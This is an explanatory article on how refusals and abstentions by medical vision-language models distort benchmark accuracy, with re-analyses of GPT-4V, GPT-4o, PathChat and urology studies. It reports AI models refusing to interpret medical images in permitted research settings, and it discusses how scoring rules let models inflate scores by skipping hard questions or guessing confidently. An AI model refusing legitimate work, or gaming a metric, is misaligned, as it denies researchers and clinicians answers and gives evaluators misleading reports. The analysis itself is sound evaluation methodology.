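# Refusals and abstentions in medical vision-language models, and why accuracy over attempted answers can mislead

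## Refusal, abstention and the two kinds of accuracy

A medical vision-language model takes a medical image and a written question and answers in text. For example, a user might upload a chest X-ray and ask whether there is fluid around the lungs, and the model might answer with "Yes", a sentence or a paragraph. *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual construction, in which a vision encoder turns the image into numbers, a small adapter converts those numbers into a form that a large language model can process, and the language model writes the reply. Medical versions such as MedGemma and Lingshu are general models with further training on medical images and text.

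Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images with questions and known answers. Two older ones are VQA-RAD, with 315 radiology images and 3,515 question-answer pairs, and SLAKE, with 642 images and over 14,000 pairs. Some questions are closed, such as "are regions of the brain infarcted?", and others are open, such as "what abnormality is seen?". The closed example comes from *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026), and its answer is "yes".

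Butsanets and colleagues mark replies differently for each question format. For yes-or-no questions, they check whether the reply contains the expected word. For multiple-choice questions, a program extracts the option letter. For open questions, a second language model compares the reply with the reference answer, and on a sample of 380 replies it agreed with human reviewers 90.6% of the time. All three methods mark every reply as correct or incorrect, with no separate category for refusals. "I am not able to interpret medical images" contains no option letter, so it counts as an error, just as a missed tumour does. Other researchers exclude such replies from the total, which can change a model's score by more than twenty points and reverse the ranking of two models.

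### Ways of not answering

A non-answer is any response that nobody can score as right or wrong. It helps to sort non-answers by cause.

A refusal comes from a rule, safety training or a filter, regardless of what the model could have said about the image. In *An Exploratory Study*, Yudovich, Mainer and colleagues (2026) gave 16 urology images to four consumer chatbots in May 2025. Gemini 1.5 declined all 16 and Microsoft's Copilot declined four, while ChatGPT-4o and Grok answered everything. Every refusal was a content-policy message. The test therefore does not measure how well Gemini reads a urology scan.

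An abstention is a non-answer given because the model is unsure or because the image does not support an answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight systems and, in one condition, replaced the X-rays with a photograph of a cat. In 1,562 cases, Gemma-4-26B correctly replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B were given the same photograph, and whenever they answered a question about whether a finding was present, they answered No. A fluent answer when the image does not support one is called a silent failure. Declining to answer when the image does support an answer is called a false abstention.

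The remaining non-answers are unusable outputs. In the same study, LLaVA-Med-7B returned 34 empty replies when the real X-rays were included. DeepSeek-R1-7B, which writes out its reasoning first, had 150 replies cut off by its length limit before it reached a final answer. When Lotfinia and colleagues reran the cut-off replies with four times the limit, the share of questions answered rose from 93.9% to 99.8%. Those non-answers were due more to the length limit the evaluators chose than to the model's caution.

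How often a model answers also depends on the wording of the prompt. On 452 of the X-ray questions, Lotfinia and colleagues tried a shorter prompt, without the instruction to reply in a single word. Gemma-4-26B then answered only 54.2% of them and LLaVA-Med-7B only 1.5%. That 1.5% was counted by mistake, because the program had found a "No" in sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number".

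Published non-answer rates often mix these causes. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as any refusal to answer and includes unanswerable questions, low confidence and possible harm among the reasons for it. It also describes partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer but then guesses. Graders of text benchmarks commonly put all non-answers under one label. In *Cortex* (2026), for example, "not attempted" covers explicit refusals, admissions of ignorance and answers too vague to check.

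A refusal rate can change with a company's policy while the model's ability to read images stays the same, so it is useful to separate the causes of refusal. The rate can also change with language. In *HealMed* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions in nine languages, GPT-4o refused 0.44% of open-ended questions overall but 2.00% of those in Zulu. *HealMed* warns against attributing such differences purely to capability. When a model declines fewer than one question in two hundred, as GPT-4o did overall, the method of counting declined questions hardly affects its measured accuracy.

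### Coverage, two accuracies and a range

Take a benchmark of N questions. A model gives R non-answers, of whatever kind, and C correct answers. Three ratios describe the result:

- Coverage, the share of all questions that the model answers, is (N − R)/N.
- Overall accuracy, in which a non-answer earns nothing, is C/N.
- Attempted accuracy, which leaves non-answers out, is C/(N − R).

Multiplying coverage by attempted accuracy cancels the term N − R and leaves C/N, so

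overall accuracy = coverage × attempted accuracy.

Any two of the ratios therefore give the third. Attempted accuracy is never lower than overall accuracy. If a model has at least one correct answer, the two are equal only when it answers every question.

The score a model would have reached by answering every question depends on how many of the R declined questions it would have got right, so neither ratio gives that score. The accuracy bounds are C/N, if all those answers would have been wrong, and (C + R)/N, if all would have been right. They differ by R/N, the share of questions declined, so the range widens as the model declines more questions.

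Statisticians call this method worst-case bounds. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran tried it in 1953 on surveys with missing replies and gave it up because the ranges were often too wide to be useful. For a benchmark, the width is itself informative because it measures how much of the result is unobserved.

### Two models and a hundred X-rays

Suppose two models face the same 100 X-ray questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 75 right. Model B answers 60 and gets 51 right.

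| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 51% |
| Attempted accuracy | 75% | 85% |
| Accuracy bounds | 75% to 75% | 51% to 91% |
| Correct on the 60 questions both answered | 54 (90%) | 51 (85%) |

A also answered the 60 questions that B attempted and got 54 of them right, more than B did. Yet B's attempted accuracy is ten points higher than A's, so a paper that reported only that figure would make B look better at reading X-rays.

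B's 85% looks good because the 60 questions it answered were easy. A answered all 100, and its results roughly show the difference in difficulty. It got 90% right on the questions B answered, but only 21 out of 40, or 52.5%, on the ones B left unanswered.

The bounds allow B to be the better model over all 100 questions. To match A, B would need to answer 24 of the 40 declined questions correctly, a success rate of 60%, compared with A's 52.5% on the same questions. If the questions are yes-or-no, random guessing would get 20 right on average, giving B an overall accuracy of 71%. B would therefore have to beat A on the hard questions after trailing on the easy ones, and nothing in the data suggests that it would.

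The last row of the table is a matched-item comparison, which scores two models on only the questions that both answered. This removes the advantage a model gains from answering easier questions than the other. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared their systems this way, some gaps shrank and others grew. One of their controls was a language model, MedGemma-27B-text, that received the question but no X-ray. On attempted accuracy, it led LLaVA-Med-7B by 7.4 points and Mistral-Small-4-119B by 8.7. On shared questions, its lead over LLaVA-Med-7B shrank to 4.6 points and its lead over Mistral-Small-4-119B grew to 10.1.

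Matching leaves fewer questions to compare, and in the invented example A's lead on the shared set is three questions, which could easily be luck. The shared set also depends on which questions the less willing model answers. Yudovich and colleagues compared three chatbots on the 12 images that all three had interpreted, which excluded exactly the four for which Copilot had given no interpretation. ChatGPT's average lead over Copilot on those 12 images is about 1.4 points on a five-point scale, calculated from the study's image-by-image scores. Over all 16 images, with each refusal given the lowest score, the lead is about 1.8 points. Part of that increase comes from the researchers' decision to score refusals that way, but a doctor who needed those four readings would not have had them.

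### Why the declined questions are not a random sample

Attempted accuracy represents accuracy on the whole test only when the skipped questions are a uniformly random subset. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), who treat abstentions as missing data, state this condition in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* and call it unrealistic. A model is meant to abstain on the questions it would get wrong.

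The text-only control declined 251 questions, all of which asked whether a sentence from a radiology report matched the X-ray. It declined none of the 1,852 plainer questions about whether a finding was present. On the 696 sentence questions, its accuracy was 46.1% over attempted answers and 29.5% with declined questions counted as wrong. The upper bound, if it had answered every declined question correctly, is about 65.5%. Over the full question set, counting declined questions as wrong lowers its accuracy from 55.3% to 49.8%. Answering No to every question scores 52.0%, so the control beats a constant answer only when declined questions are left out.

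Copilot refused three of the four ultrasound images in the set and only one other image. A filter like this may block questions regardless of their difficulty. If the model would have found the blocked questions easy, attempted accuracy could understate its ability. Abstentions more often cause attempted accuracy to overstate ability. *JMed48k* (2026) removed the images from exam questions and forced GPT-5 to guess at ones it had declined. It got 25% of them right, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

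Choe and colleagues show that the missing score can be estimated if every question has some chance of being answered. If the model always declines a certain kind of question, the score cannot be estimated, because the data would look the same however badly the model would do on those questions. Repeating a question can help with a chatbot, which may decline once and then answer. It does not help when a filter blocks the same image every time, and the missing score can then only be bounded.

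Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explore the Hallucination on Low-level Perception for MLLMs*, asked models about blur, lighting and similar qualities in ordinary pictures, with an "I don't know" option for each question. On questions beginning with "How" about pairs of images, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 64.9% and GPT-4o answered 96.3%. Gemini was more accurate on the questions it attempted (69.7% to 65.1%), but GPT-4o was more accurate over all questions (62.7% to 45.3%). Had each model answered every question, Gemini's accuracy would have been between 45.3% and 80.4% and GPT-4o's between 62.7% and 66.4%, so either could have scored higher.

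To examine the abstentions, Sun and colleagues removed the "I don't know" option and made each model choose an answer. Their score for appropriate abstention counts only abstentions on questions that the model then got wrong. In the published results for image pairs, that score equals the entire abstention rate for every model and every question type. Taken literally, this means that the models got every declined question wrong when forced to answer, even yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would get about half right. That is hard to believe, so the forced answers are a poor guide to where Gemini falls within its range.

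### What each accuracy rewards

A model can raise its attempted accuracy by skipping questions it is less sure of. If it answers only one question and gets it right, it scores 100%. An extra answer raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds the model's current attempted accuracy. Model B, whose attempted accuracy is 85%, would lower its expected score by answering a question it had an 80% chance of getting right, even though most doctors would want that answer.

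Overall accuracy rewards guessing because a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, while a guess has some chance of being right. If B flipped a coin on each of the 40 questions it declined, it would gain about 20 points of overall accuracy but also produce about 20 wrong readings. In a clinic, a radiologist reviews the questions a model leaves unanswered but may not review a confident wrong answer.

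OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on text questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model's overall accuracy is two points higher, but it made almost three times as many errors. Attempted accuracy is about 24% for o4-mini and 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The paper behind the post, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), reviewed ten influential evaluations and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of scoring helps confident falsehoods persist in current models.

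Attempted accuracy and coverage are much harder to misread when reported together than when either is reported alone. Together they still describe the model at only one level of coverage. If the model supplies a confidence score, an evaluator can trace how the error rate changes as coverage rises.

### Where "correct given attempted" comes from

Researchers have studied classifiers that may decline to answer since the 1950s, and they call accuracy on the answered items the selective score. The phrase now common in language-model evaluation, "correct given attempted", comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions without images that OpenAI released in October 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and reported this score alongside "overall correct".

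In their results, the two models' ranking reverses when only attempted questions are counted. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%, but Claude left 35.0% unattempted and GPT-4o only 1.0%. On attempted questions, Claude led 44.5% to 38.0%. (The printed 38.0% is probably an error, since 38.2 divided by 0.99 is 38.6, but Claude leads either way.) The accuracy bounds are 38.2% to 39.2% for GPT-4o and 28.9% to 63.9% for Claude.

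Wei and colleagues also wanted a single number, so they proposed the F-score, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which equals 2C/(2N − R) in the notation above. They acknowledged a flaw in it, which is that a model gains by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure. The threshold is actually lower. One more attempt, with probability p of being right, adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is greater than half the current F-score. For GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4%, the threshold is about 19%. Wei and colleagues also suggested subtracting points for wrong answers, which requires someone to decide how bad a wrong answer is.

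Later benchmarks kept the ratio and sometimes renamed it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports "attempted-accuracy" and a "hedging rate", with plain accuracy as the main measure. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* lists attempted accuracy alongside the correct, incorrect and unattempted shares. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* instead discourages abstention with the instruction, "This is a guessing game, not a test." If the models comply, coverage approaches 100% and the two accuracies converge. But the score then describes a model instructed to guess, and hardly anyone would give that instruction to a system reading X-rays.

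## GPT-4V studies that left out unanswered images

OpenAI released GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, in September 2023. It was the company's first widely used image-reading model, and hospital researchers soon tried it on scans and tissue slides. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reported that medically trained testers had received both right and wrong answers to the same question about a medical image. One danger was confusing left and right, since the left side of a scan normally shows the patient's right. OpenAI did not consider the model fit for "any medical function". GPT-4V often declined to interpret medical images, so researchers had to decide how to count the refusals.

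The scores in these studies are now out of date, but the ways of counting non-answers have changed much less. Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) report in *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* that GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, from November 2023, scored 45% on that exam, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 85%.

### 230 emergency-room images

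Brin, Sorin and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis*, tested GPT-4V on 230 emergency room images from an Israeli hospital. They chose clear-cut cases that a first-year radiology resident should be able to read, and 111 of the images were normal. For each image, GPT-4V had to give the type of scan, the part of the body, and the pathology (or "normal").

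GPT-4V sometimes replied that it was "unable to provide diagnoses or interpret medical images" or wrote only "unknown" in a field. Brin and colleagues left out both kinds of reply and calculated accuracy over the remaining answers. This removed 9 images for type of scan, 13 for body part and 14 for pathology. The last two columns below include these images.

| Field | Correct / answered | Attempted accuracy | Overall accuracy (of 230) | Accuracy bounds |
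|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 221 / 221 | 100% | 96.1% | 96.1% to 100% |
| Body part | 189 / 217 | 87.1% | 82.2% | 82.2% to 87.8% |
| Pathology | 76 / 216 | 35.2% | 33.0% | 33.0% to 39.1% |

The changes are small because GPT-4V answered at least 94% of the images for every field. They do not change the study's conclusion that GPT-4V could not be relied on to read scans. Answering "normal" for every image would have scored 48.3% on pathology, nine points more than GPT-4V would have scored if it had also answered all 14 missing images correctly.

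Leaving out unanswered images also raises error rates. GPT-4V invented a pathology in 101 images, or 46.8% of those it answered and 43.9% of the whole set.

Ultrasound scans made up 74 of the 230 images but accounted for 10 of the 13 missing body-part answers and 8 of the 14 missing pathology answers. When missing answers count as wrong, accuracy in identifying the body part falls from 60.9% to 52.7% for ultrasound, but by only about two percentage points each for CT and X-ray.

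Five of those eight ultrasound images were probably testicular scans, although the set had only 18 of these. Brin and colleagues report 7.7% pathology accuracy on testicular ultrasound, which with so few images must mean one correct out of 13. A filter against sexual content could cause this pattern, but GPT-4V may also have failed to recognize the images, since it identified the body part in only one of 15 testicular scans. The study pooled refusals with replies of "unknown", so its published figures cannot show which explanation is right.

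### Failed queries in the PathChat comparison

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology*, kept the failed queries and marked them wrong. They compared PathChat, their vision-language model for microscope images of tissue, with GPT-4V and two open models, LLaVA 1.5 and LLaVA-Med. The shared test had 52 images, each with ten possible diagnoses. Every model was tested on each image twice, once with the image alone and once with a short clinical summary that could include the patient's age, sex, symptoms and radiology findings.

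When GPT-4V replied that it could not interpret the image and recommended a medical professional, Lu and colleagues sent the same query again, up to three attempts in all. GPT-4V eventually answered 28 of the 52 questions without context and 47 with it. As well as scoring the remaining queries as incorrect, the researchers scored all four models on only the questions that GPT-4V had answered, which is a matched-item comparison. Both sets of results are in the supplement to *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology*:

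| | Image only, all 52 | Image only, the 28 answered | With context, all 52 | With context, the 47 answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathChat | 78.8% | 78.6% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4V | 25.0% | 46.4% | 63.5% | 70.2% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 28.8% | 28.6% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| LLaVA-Med | 11.5% | 7.1% | 25.0% | 23.4% |

Without context, GPT-4V scores below LLaVA 1.5 when all 52 questions are counted, with 13 correct against 15, but well above it when only the 28 questions GPT-4V answered are counted. GPT-4V refused the other 24, and two correct answers among them would have tied the scores. Random guessing among ten options would get 2.4 of the 24 right on average, so GPT-4V's low rank is weak evidence of how well it reads slides.

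PathChat scores higher than GPT-4V however the refusals are counted. Even if GPT-4V had answered all 24 refused questions correctly, its accuracy would have been 71.2%, below PathChat's 78.8%.

On the 24 questions that GPT-4V refused, PathChat got 19 right (79.2%) and LLaVA 1.5 got seven (29.2%), almost exactly their rates on the questions that GPT-4V answered. So GPT-4V does not seem to have been refusing the harder images, and its 46.4% may be a fair estimate of what it would have scored on the full set. With 28 questions, though, the estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 28.6% to 64.3%).

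*A Foundational Multimodal Vision Language AI Assistant for Human Pathology* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier, smaller version of the test, with a different result. GPT-4V answered 12 of the 23 questions from the image alone and refused the other 11. PathChat got eight of those 12 right, and all 11 of the refused ones. Dropping the refused questions would therefore have cut PathChat's lead over GPT-4V from 61 percentage points to 25.

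Refusals also distort how much clinical context appears to help. In the 2024 results, context raised GPT-4V's overall accuracy by 38.5 points, but its accuracy on attempted questions by only 23.8. Much of the larger gain came from GPT-4V answering 19 more questions. PathChat, whose score included no refusals, gained 11.6 points.

The researchers also asked open-ended questions, some of which needed no image. In the 2023 version, GPT-4V refused 14 of 47 questions about microscopic appearance and 4 of 23 about diagnosis, but only 1 of 40 about further tests and none of 26 about clinical background, such as treatment. Leaving out the refused questions shifts the test away from image reading and toward general medical knowledge.

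In the 2024 version, GPT-4V refused 38 of the 260 open-ended questions. Lu and colleagues had pathologists grade these refusals along with the other replies, without knowing which model had written each one. Two pathologists agreed on the grades for 235 questions. GPT-4V scored 52.3% on those, and 59.9% on the 202 of them that it had not refused. These scores correspond to 123 and 121 correct replies, so the pathologists apparently accepted two of the refusals as correct, which can happen when a reply declines the request but still contains enough information to satisfy a grader.

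### Why the number of attempts matters

GPT-4V's coverage of 28 out of 52 includes answers it gave after up to three attempts. It could have answered fewer with only one attempt, and we can roughly calculate how many fewer.

Suppose that GPT-4V refuses a given question with probability r on each attempt, independently of earlier attempts. It then refuses three times in a row with probability r³. In the image-only test, 24 of 52 questions ended that way, so the average of r³ is about 46.2%. The refusal rate for a single attempt is the average of r, and it depends on how the refusals are spread:

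- If GPT-4V always refuses some questions and never refuses the others, retries change nothing and the single-attempt rate is also 46.2%.
- If every question has the same chance of refusal, the rate is the cube root of 46.2%, or 77.3%.

Every other spread falls between these two values. A single attempt per question would therefore have given coverage between 23% and 54%. With clinical context, the same calculation gives 54% to 90%. Two teams could test the same model on the same images and publish very different coverage, and hence different overall accuracy, just because one retried more often. The limit on attempts also matters for GPT-4o's results on 35,711 brain MRI slices.

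Lu and colleagues retried only after a refusal, so GPT-4V did not get extra chances to correct a wrong answer. The wording of the query can also affect coverage. In *Performance of GPT-4V in Answering the Japanese Otolaryngology Board Certification Examination Questions*, GPT-4V often avoided answering when the researchers entered only the question, and its accuracy improved when they added an English translation and further instructions.

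### Exclusion in a 2026 urology study

Researchers still leave out unanswered images. In a urology comparison published in October 2026, Yudovich and colleagues dropped Gemini from the later analyses because it had declined all 16 images. They could hardly have included it in a comparison of interpretations, because its attempted accuracy is zero divided by zero. Its overall accuracy is 0%, and its accuracy bounds are 0% and 100%. The study does report the refusal rate as a separate result.

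Copilot declined four of the 16 images. Yudovich and colleagues count these refusals as errors when scoring how often it named the type of scan, giving it 10 out of 16 (62.5%). Over the 12 images it attempted, the score would be 83.3%. Their main comparison of interpretations, however, leaves the refusals out.

In one part of the study, leaving out refusals changed the statistical result. The researchers added a red arrow pointing to the key finding in each image and asked the chatbots again. On the 12 shared images, the scores of ChatGPT, Grok and Copilot did not differ detectably (P = 0.15). When the researchers restored all 16 images and gave each refusal the lowest score, the scores differed significantly (P = 0.007), and Copilot's median fell from 3.5 to 2.5 out of 5. Both samples are too small to support strong conclusions about the models in general.

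*Assessment of Correctness, Content Omission, and Risk of Harm*, a study of ophthalmology questions, counted Gemini 1.5 Pro's two refusals among 120 questions as incorrect. Excluding them would have raised the model's score only slightly, from 49.2% to 50.0%.

### Invalid replies about thyroid scans

*A Multimodal Large Language Model as an End-to-End Classifier* (Sng, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) kept every failed reply in the total. The researchers asked LLaVA, LLaVA-Med and OpenAI's o3 to grade 192 thyroid nodules on ultrasound images using TI-RADS, which gives points for five visible features and converts the sum into a risk level from 1 to 5. They used two prompts, two versions of each image and three repeats, which produced 6,912 replies across the three models.

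Of these, 802 (11.6%) were invalid. The rate was 1.3% for o3, 8.5% for LLaVA and 25.0% for LLaVA-Med. Most invalid replies were statements such as "I am unable to view the image itself", even though the researchers had supplied the image. In others, the model gave letters instead of numbers or strayed from the task, in one case by citing a grading scale from an "Ultrasound Institute of New York". Sng and colleagues counted all invalid replies as inaccurate because they wanted to measure how the models would perform in real use.

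Their scoring rule reduced the penalty, however, because it counted a model as accurate on a case if at least one of its three replies matched the radiologist's grade. An invalid reply did no harm when either of the other two was right. This is much more generous than retrying after a refusal. The nodule's shape, for example, has only two possible scores, so three random guesses would include the right one 87.5% of the time, compared with o3's score of 90%.

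For the final risk level, o3 was accurate on 56% of cases, LLaVA on 36% and LLaVA-Med on 35%. Each model had 768 cases with three replies each, and the effect of excluding cases without a valid reply depends on how the invalid replies were distributed. If LLaVA-Med's 575 invalid replies were spread out so that every case had at least one valid reply, its accuracy would stay at 35%. If they were concentrated in as few cases as possible, 191 cases had no valid reply, and its accuracy on the rest would be about 47%. The same calculation gives LLaVA at most 39% and o3 at most 57%. Exclusion could therefore have put LLaVA-Med clearly ahead of LLaVA, but o3 would have stayed first.

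## GPT-4o on 35,711 brain MRI slices

In *Do LLMs Have ‘the Eye’ for MRI?* (2025), Sozer, Sahin and colleagues ran a far larger test than any of the GPT-4V studies. They sent all 35,711 slices from the brain MRI scans of 500 patients, one at a time, to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an early vision version of xAI's Grok. Most of the patients had tumours, and 93 had no pathology. The models had to say whether each slice showed any pathology and which of four MRI sequences it came from: T1, T2, FLAIR, or T1 after an injection of contrast dye (T1c). A sequence is a scanner setting that makes some tissues brighter than others.

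The researchers queried the models between November 20 and December 10, 2024. If a reply was not in the correct format, their program tried up to two more times and then recorded "Not answered". Gemini and Grok answered every slice on the first attempt. GPT-4o never answered 10,006 slices (28.02%).

In those 10,006 non-answers, GPT-4o sometimes raised ethical objections and sometimes said that it could not decide, and the reason it gave could change between attempts at the same slice. When a peer reviewer asked for a breakdown, Sozer and colleagues replied that this variation made a systematic analysis impossible. They could still have counted the reasons reply by reply, which would have separated refusals from abstentions. They suspect that the non-answers result from an OpenAI training method that rewards a model for following written safety rules. That would explain the ethical objections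 better than it explains the admissions of uncertainty.

All three models have been superseded. Google shut down Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2025, and OpenAI will shut down this version of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. xAI has retired Grok 3 and several versions of Grok 4, all newer than the Grok model in the study, according to its *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Grok |
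|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 71.98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pathology, attempted accuracy | 74.33% | 74.54% | 65.64% |
| Pathology, overall accuracy | 53.50% | 74.54% | 65.64% |
| Pathology, accuracy bounds | 53.5% to 81.5% | 74.5% | 65.6% |
| Sequence, attempted accuracy | 85.68% | 46.38% | 66.23% |
| Sequence, overall accuracy | 61.67% | 46.38% | 66.23% |
| Sequence, accuracy bounds | 61.7% to 89.7% | 46.4% | 66.2% |

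### How many slices GPT-4o answered

GPT-4o answered 25,705 of the 35,711 slices, leaving 10,006 unanswered. Sozer and colleagues also give the number answered as 22,581, but in their results table that figure is the total of correct sequence answers, and even that total is 558 too high. The table lists 6,727 correct answers out of 7,285 on T1 slices, although GPT-4o answered only 6,727 T1 slices in all. Apparently it got 6,169 right and 558 wrong, and someone added the 558 wrong answers to both the number correct and the number answered. Correcting this changes attempted accuracy on sequence from the study's 85.98% to the 85.68% in the table above.

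The study made 71,542 requests to GPT-4o, and 64% of them failed. With only one attempt per slice, coverage would have been between 27.7% and 49.8%, depending on how many of the later answers came on the second attempt rather than the third.

The request count allows a closer estimate of single-attempt coverage than was possible for GPT-4V. If each slice again has a fixed probability r of a non-answer on each request, the average of r³, the share of slices still unanswered after three requests, is 28.0%. The average of 1 + r + r², the number of requests per slice, is 2.003. These averages put the average of r between 59.5% and 60.8%, so a single attempt would have given coverage of about 40%. If attempted accuracy had stayed the same, overall accuracy on pathology would have been about 30% instead of 53.5%.

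### Naming the sequence

GPT-4o's accuracy in identifying the MRI sequence is 19 points higher than Grok's on attempted slices but almost five points lower across all slices. The study's abstract includes both of GPT-4o's figures, but its conclusion that Grok "outperforms others in sequence prediction" is true only of accuracy across all slices.

| Sequence | GPT-4o coverage | GPT-4o attempted | GPT-4o overall | Grok | Gemini |
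|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR | 81.2% | 73.2% | 59.4% | 16.9% | 22.4% |
| T2 | 65.3% | 89.6% | 58.5% | 78.2% | 14.3% |
| T1 | 72.0% | 91.7% | 66.0% | 88.1% | 81.5% |
| T1c | 68.5% | 91.9% | 63.0% | 86.5% | 72.8% |

GPT-4o ranks first on attempted accuracy for all four sequences, but on overall accuracy it ranks first only for FLAIR and last for T1 and T1c. It answered most often on FLAIR, the sequence it recognized least well, so selective answering does not explain its high attempted accuracy, at least not across sequences.

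GPT-4o would have matched Grok's accuracy over all slices if it had gotten 1,627 (16.3%) of its 10,006 unanswered slices right. Sozer and colleagues accepted T1 and T1c as correct for each other, so a random guess among the four options had a 50% chance of being correct on T1 and T1c slices and a 25% chance on FLAIR and T2 slices. Guessing on every unanswered slice would have gotten about 3,750 right and raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy to about 72%. GPT-4o scored lower than Grok overall because it often did not answer, so its lower score is poor evidence that it recognized sequences less well.

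The reversal also depends on the rule about T1 and T1c. The researchers adopted the rule because a single slice does not always show whether the patient received contrast dye, but one reviewer objected that it inflated accuracy. The rule helped Grok most, because Grok labeled 80% of the T1c slices as T1. With strict labels, overall accuracy would be 52.9% for GPT-4o and 49.0% for Grok, so GPT-4o would lead even with every non-answer counted as an error.

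### Finding pathology

On pathology, GPT-4o and Gemini have almost the same attempted accuracy, but Gemini leads by 21 points on overall accuracy. Here too, GPT-4o leads Grok by 8.7 points on attempted accuracy but trails it by 12.1 on overall accuracy. If GPT-4o had answered everything, its accuracy would have been between 53.5% and 81.5%, so it could have finished first or last.

Sozer and colleagues tested these differences with McNemar's test, which compares two models by counting the items that one got right and the other got wrong. Gemini ranked first, Grok second and GPT-4o third, with P < 0.001 for each pair. Every slice has to be marked right or wrong for this test, so the researchers marked non-answers as wrong. Non-answers make up 60% of GPT-4o's errors. Two of the three reviewers questioned marking them as wrong. Sozer and colleagues replied that the test required a binary choice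 and pointed to their other analyses, which handle non-answers differently.

The small P-values are also calculated as if the slices were independent, although there are about 71 per patient and neighbouring slices look alike. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a consensus guide to choosing performance measures for image analysis, lists ignoring this kind of grouping as a common flaw.

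GPT-4o was somewhat more likely to answer when a slice showed pathology. It answered for 5,232 of the 6,997 slices with pathology (74.8%) and about 71.3% of the normal ones. The odds of an answer were about 2.96 to 1 with pathology and 2.48 to 1 without, an odds ratio of 1.19 (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.27).

Most of that difference comes from one disease. GPT-4o answered 81.4% of the slices showing high-grade glioma, an aggressive brain tumour, but only 72.1% of those showing any other pathology, which is close to its rate on normal slices. All three models also detected high-grade glioma more often than any other condition. GPT-4o may have been more likely to answer when the abnormality was obvious, but the set included only 60 patients with high-grade glioma, so this is tentative.

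Of the slices GPT-4o left unanswered, 82.4% were normal, compared with 80.4% of all slices in the set. Sozer and colleagues suggest that most unanswered slices were normal because of a safety system that may have been meant to avoid missed disease, but nearly the same share would have been normal if GPT-4o had skipped slices at random.

The dependence changes GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly, but enough to change its rank. If GPT-4o had been as accurate on the unanswered normal slices as on the answered ones, and likewise for pathology, it would have scored 74.8% over the full set, just ahead of Gemini's 74.5%. A gap this small is weak evidence that either model is better.

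### Filling the gaps in the ROC analysis

The researchers also compared the models by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen slice with pathology gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 50%. These models gave only yes-or-no replies. *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) shows that the AUC is then the average of sensitivity, the share of pathological slices that the model calls pathological, and specificity, the share of normal slices that it calls normal.

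The first analysis excluded the slices that GPT-4o had not answered from all three models' results. On the remaining slices, Gemini scored 60.5%, Grok 57.9% and GPT-4o 57.8%. The difference between Grok and GPT-4o was not statistically significant. Grok's much lower accuracy on pathology therefore reflects its tendency to call more slices pathological, which lowers accuracy when most slices are normal.

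Over all slices, AUC was lower for both Gemini (58.5%) and Grok (56.3%). Both models must have done worse on the slices that GPT-4o skipped, with AUCs of roughly 52% to 53%, barely better than chance. Those slices were probably harder, unlike the tissue images that GPT-4V refused in the PathChat comparison, so GPT-4o's results on the slices it attempted probably overstate its performance somewhat.

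The other three analyses kept every slice and filled in the missing answers. One counted them all as positive (pathology), another counted them as negative (normal), and the third assigned them 0.5, which ranks an unanswered slice above those GPT-4o called normal and below those it called pathological. In the table of GPT-4o's results below, the sensitivity, specificity and accuracy figures come from the study's published counts, and the last two rows add the extreme cases.

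| Treatment of the 10,006 unanswered slices | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 29.8% | 85.7% | 57.8% | 74.3% |
| All filled as positive | 47.5% | 61.1% | 54.3% | 58.4% |
| All filled as negative | 22.3% | 89.8% | 56.1% | 76.6% |
| All filled as 0.5 | n/a | n/a | 56.2% | n/a |
| All wrong | 22.3% | 61.1% | 41.7% | 53.5% |
| All right | 47.5% | 89.8% | 68.7% | 81.5% |

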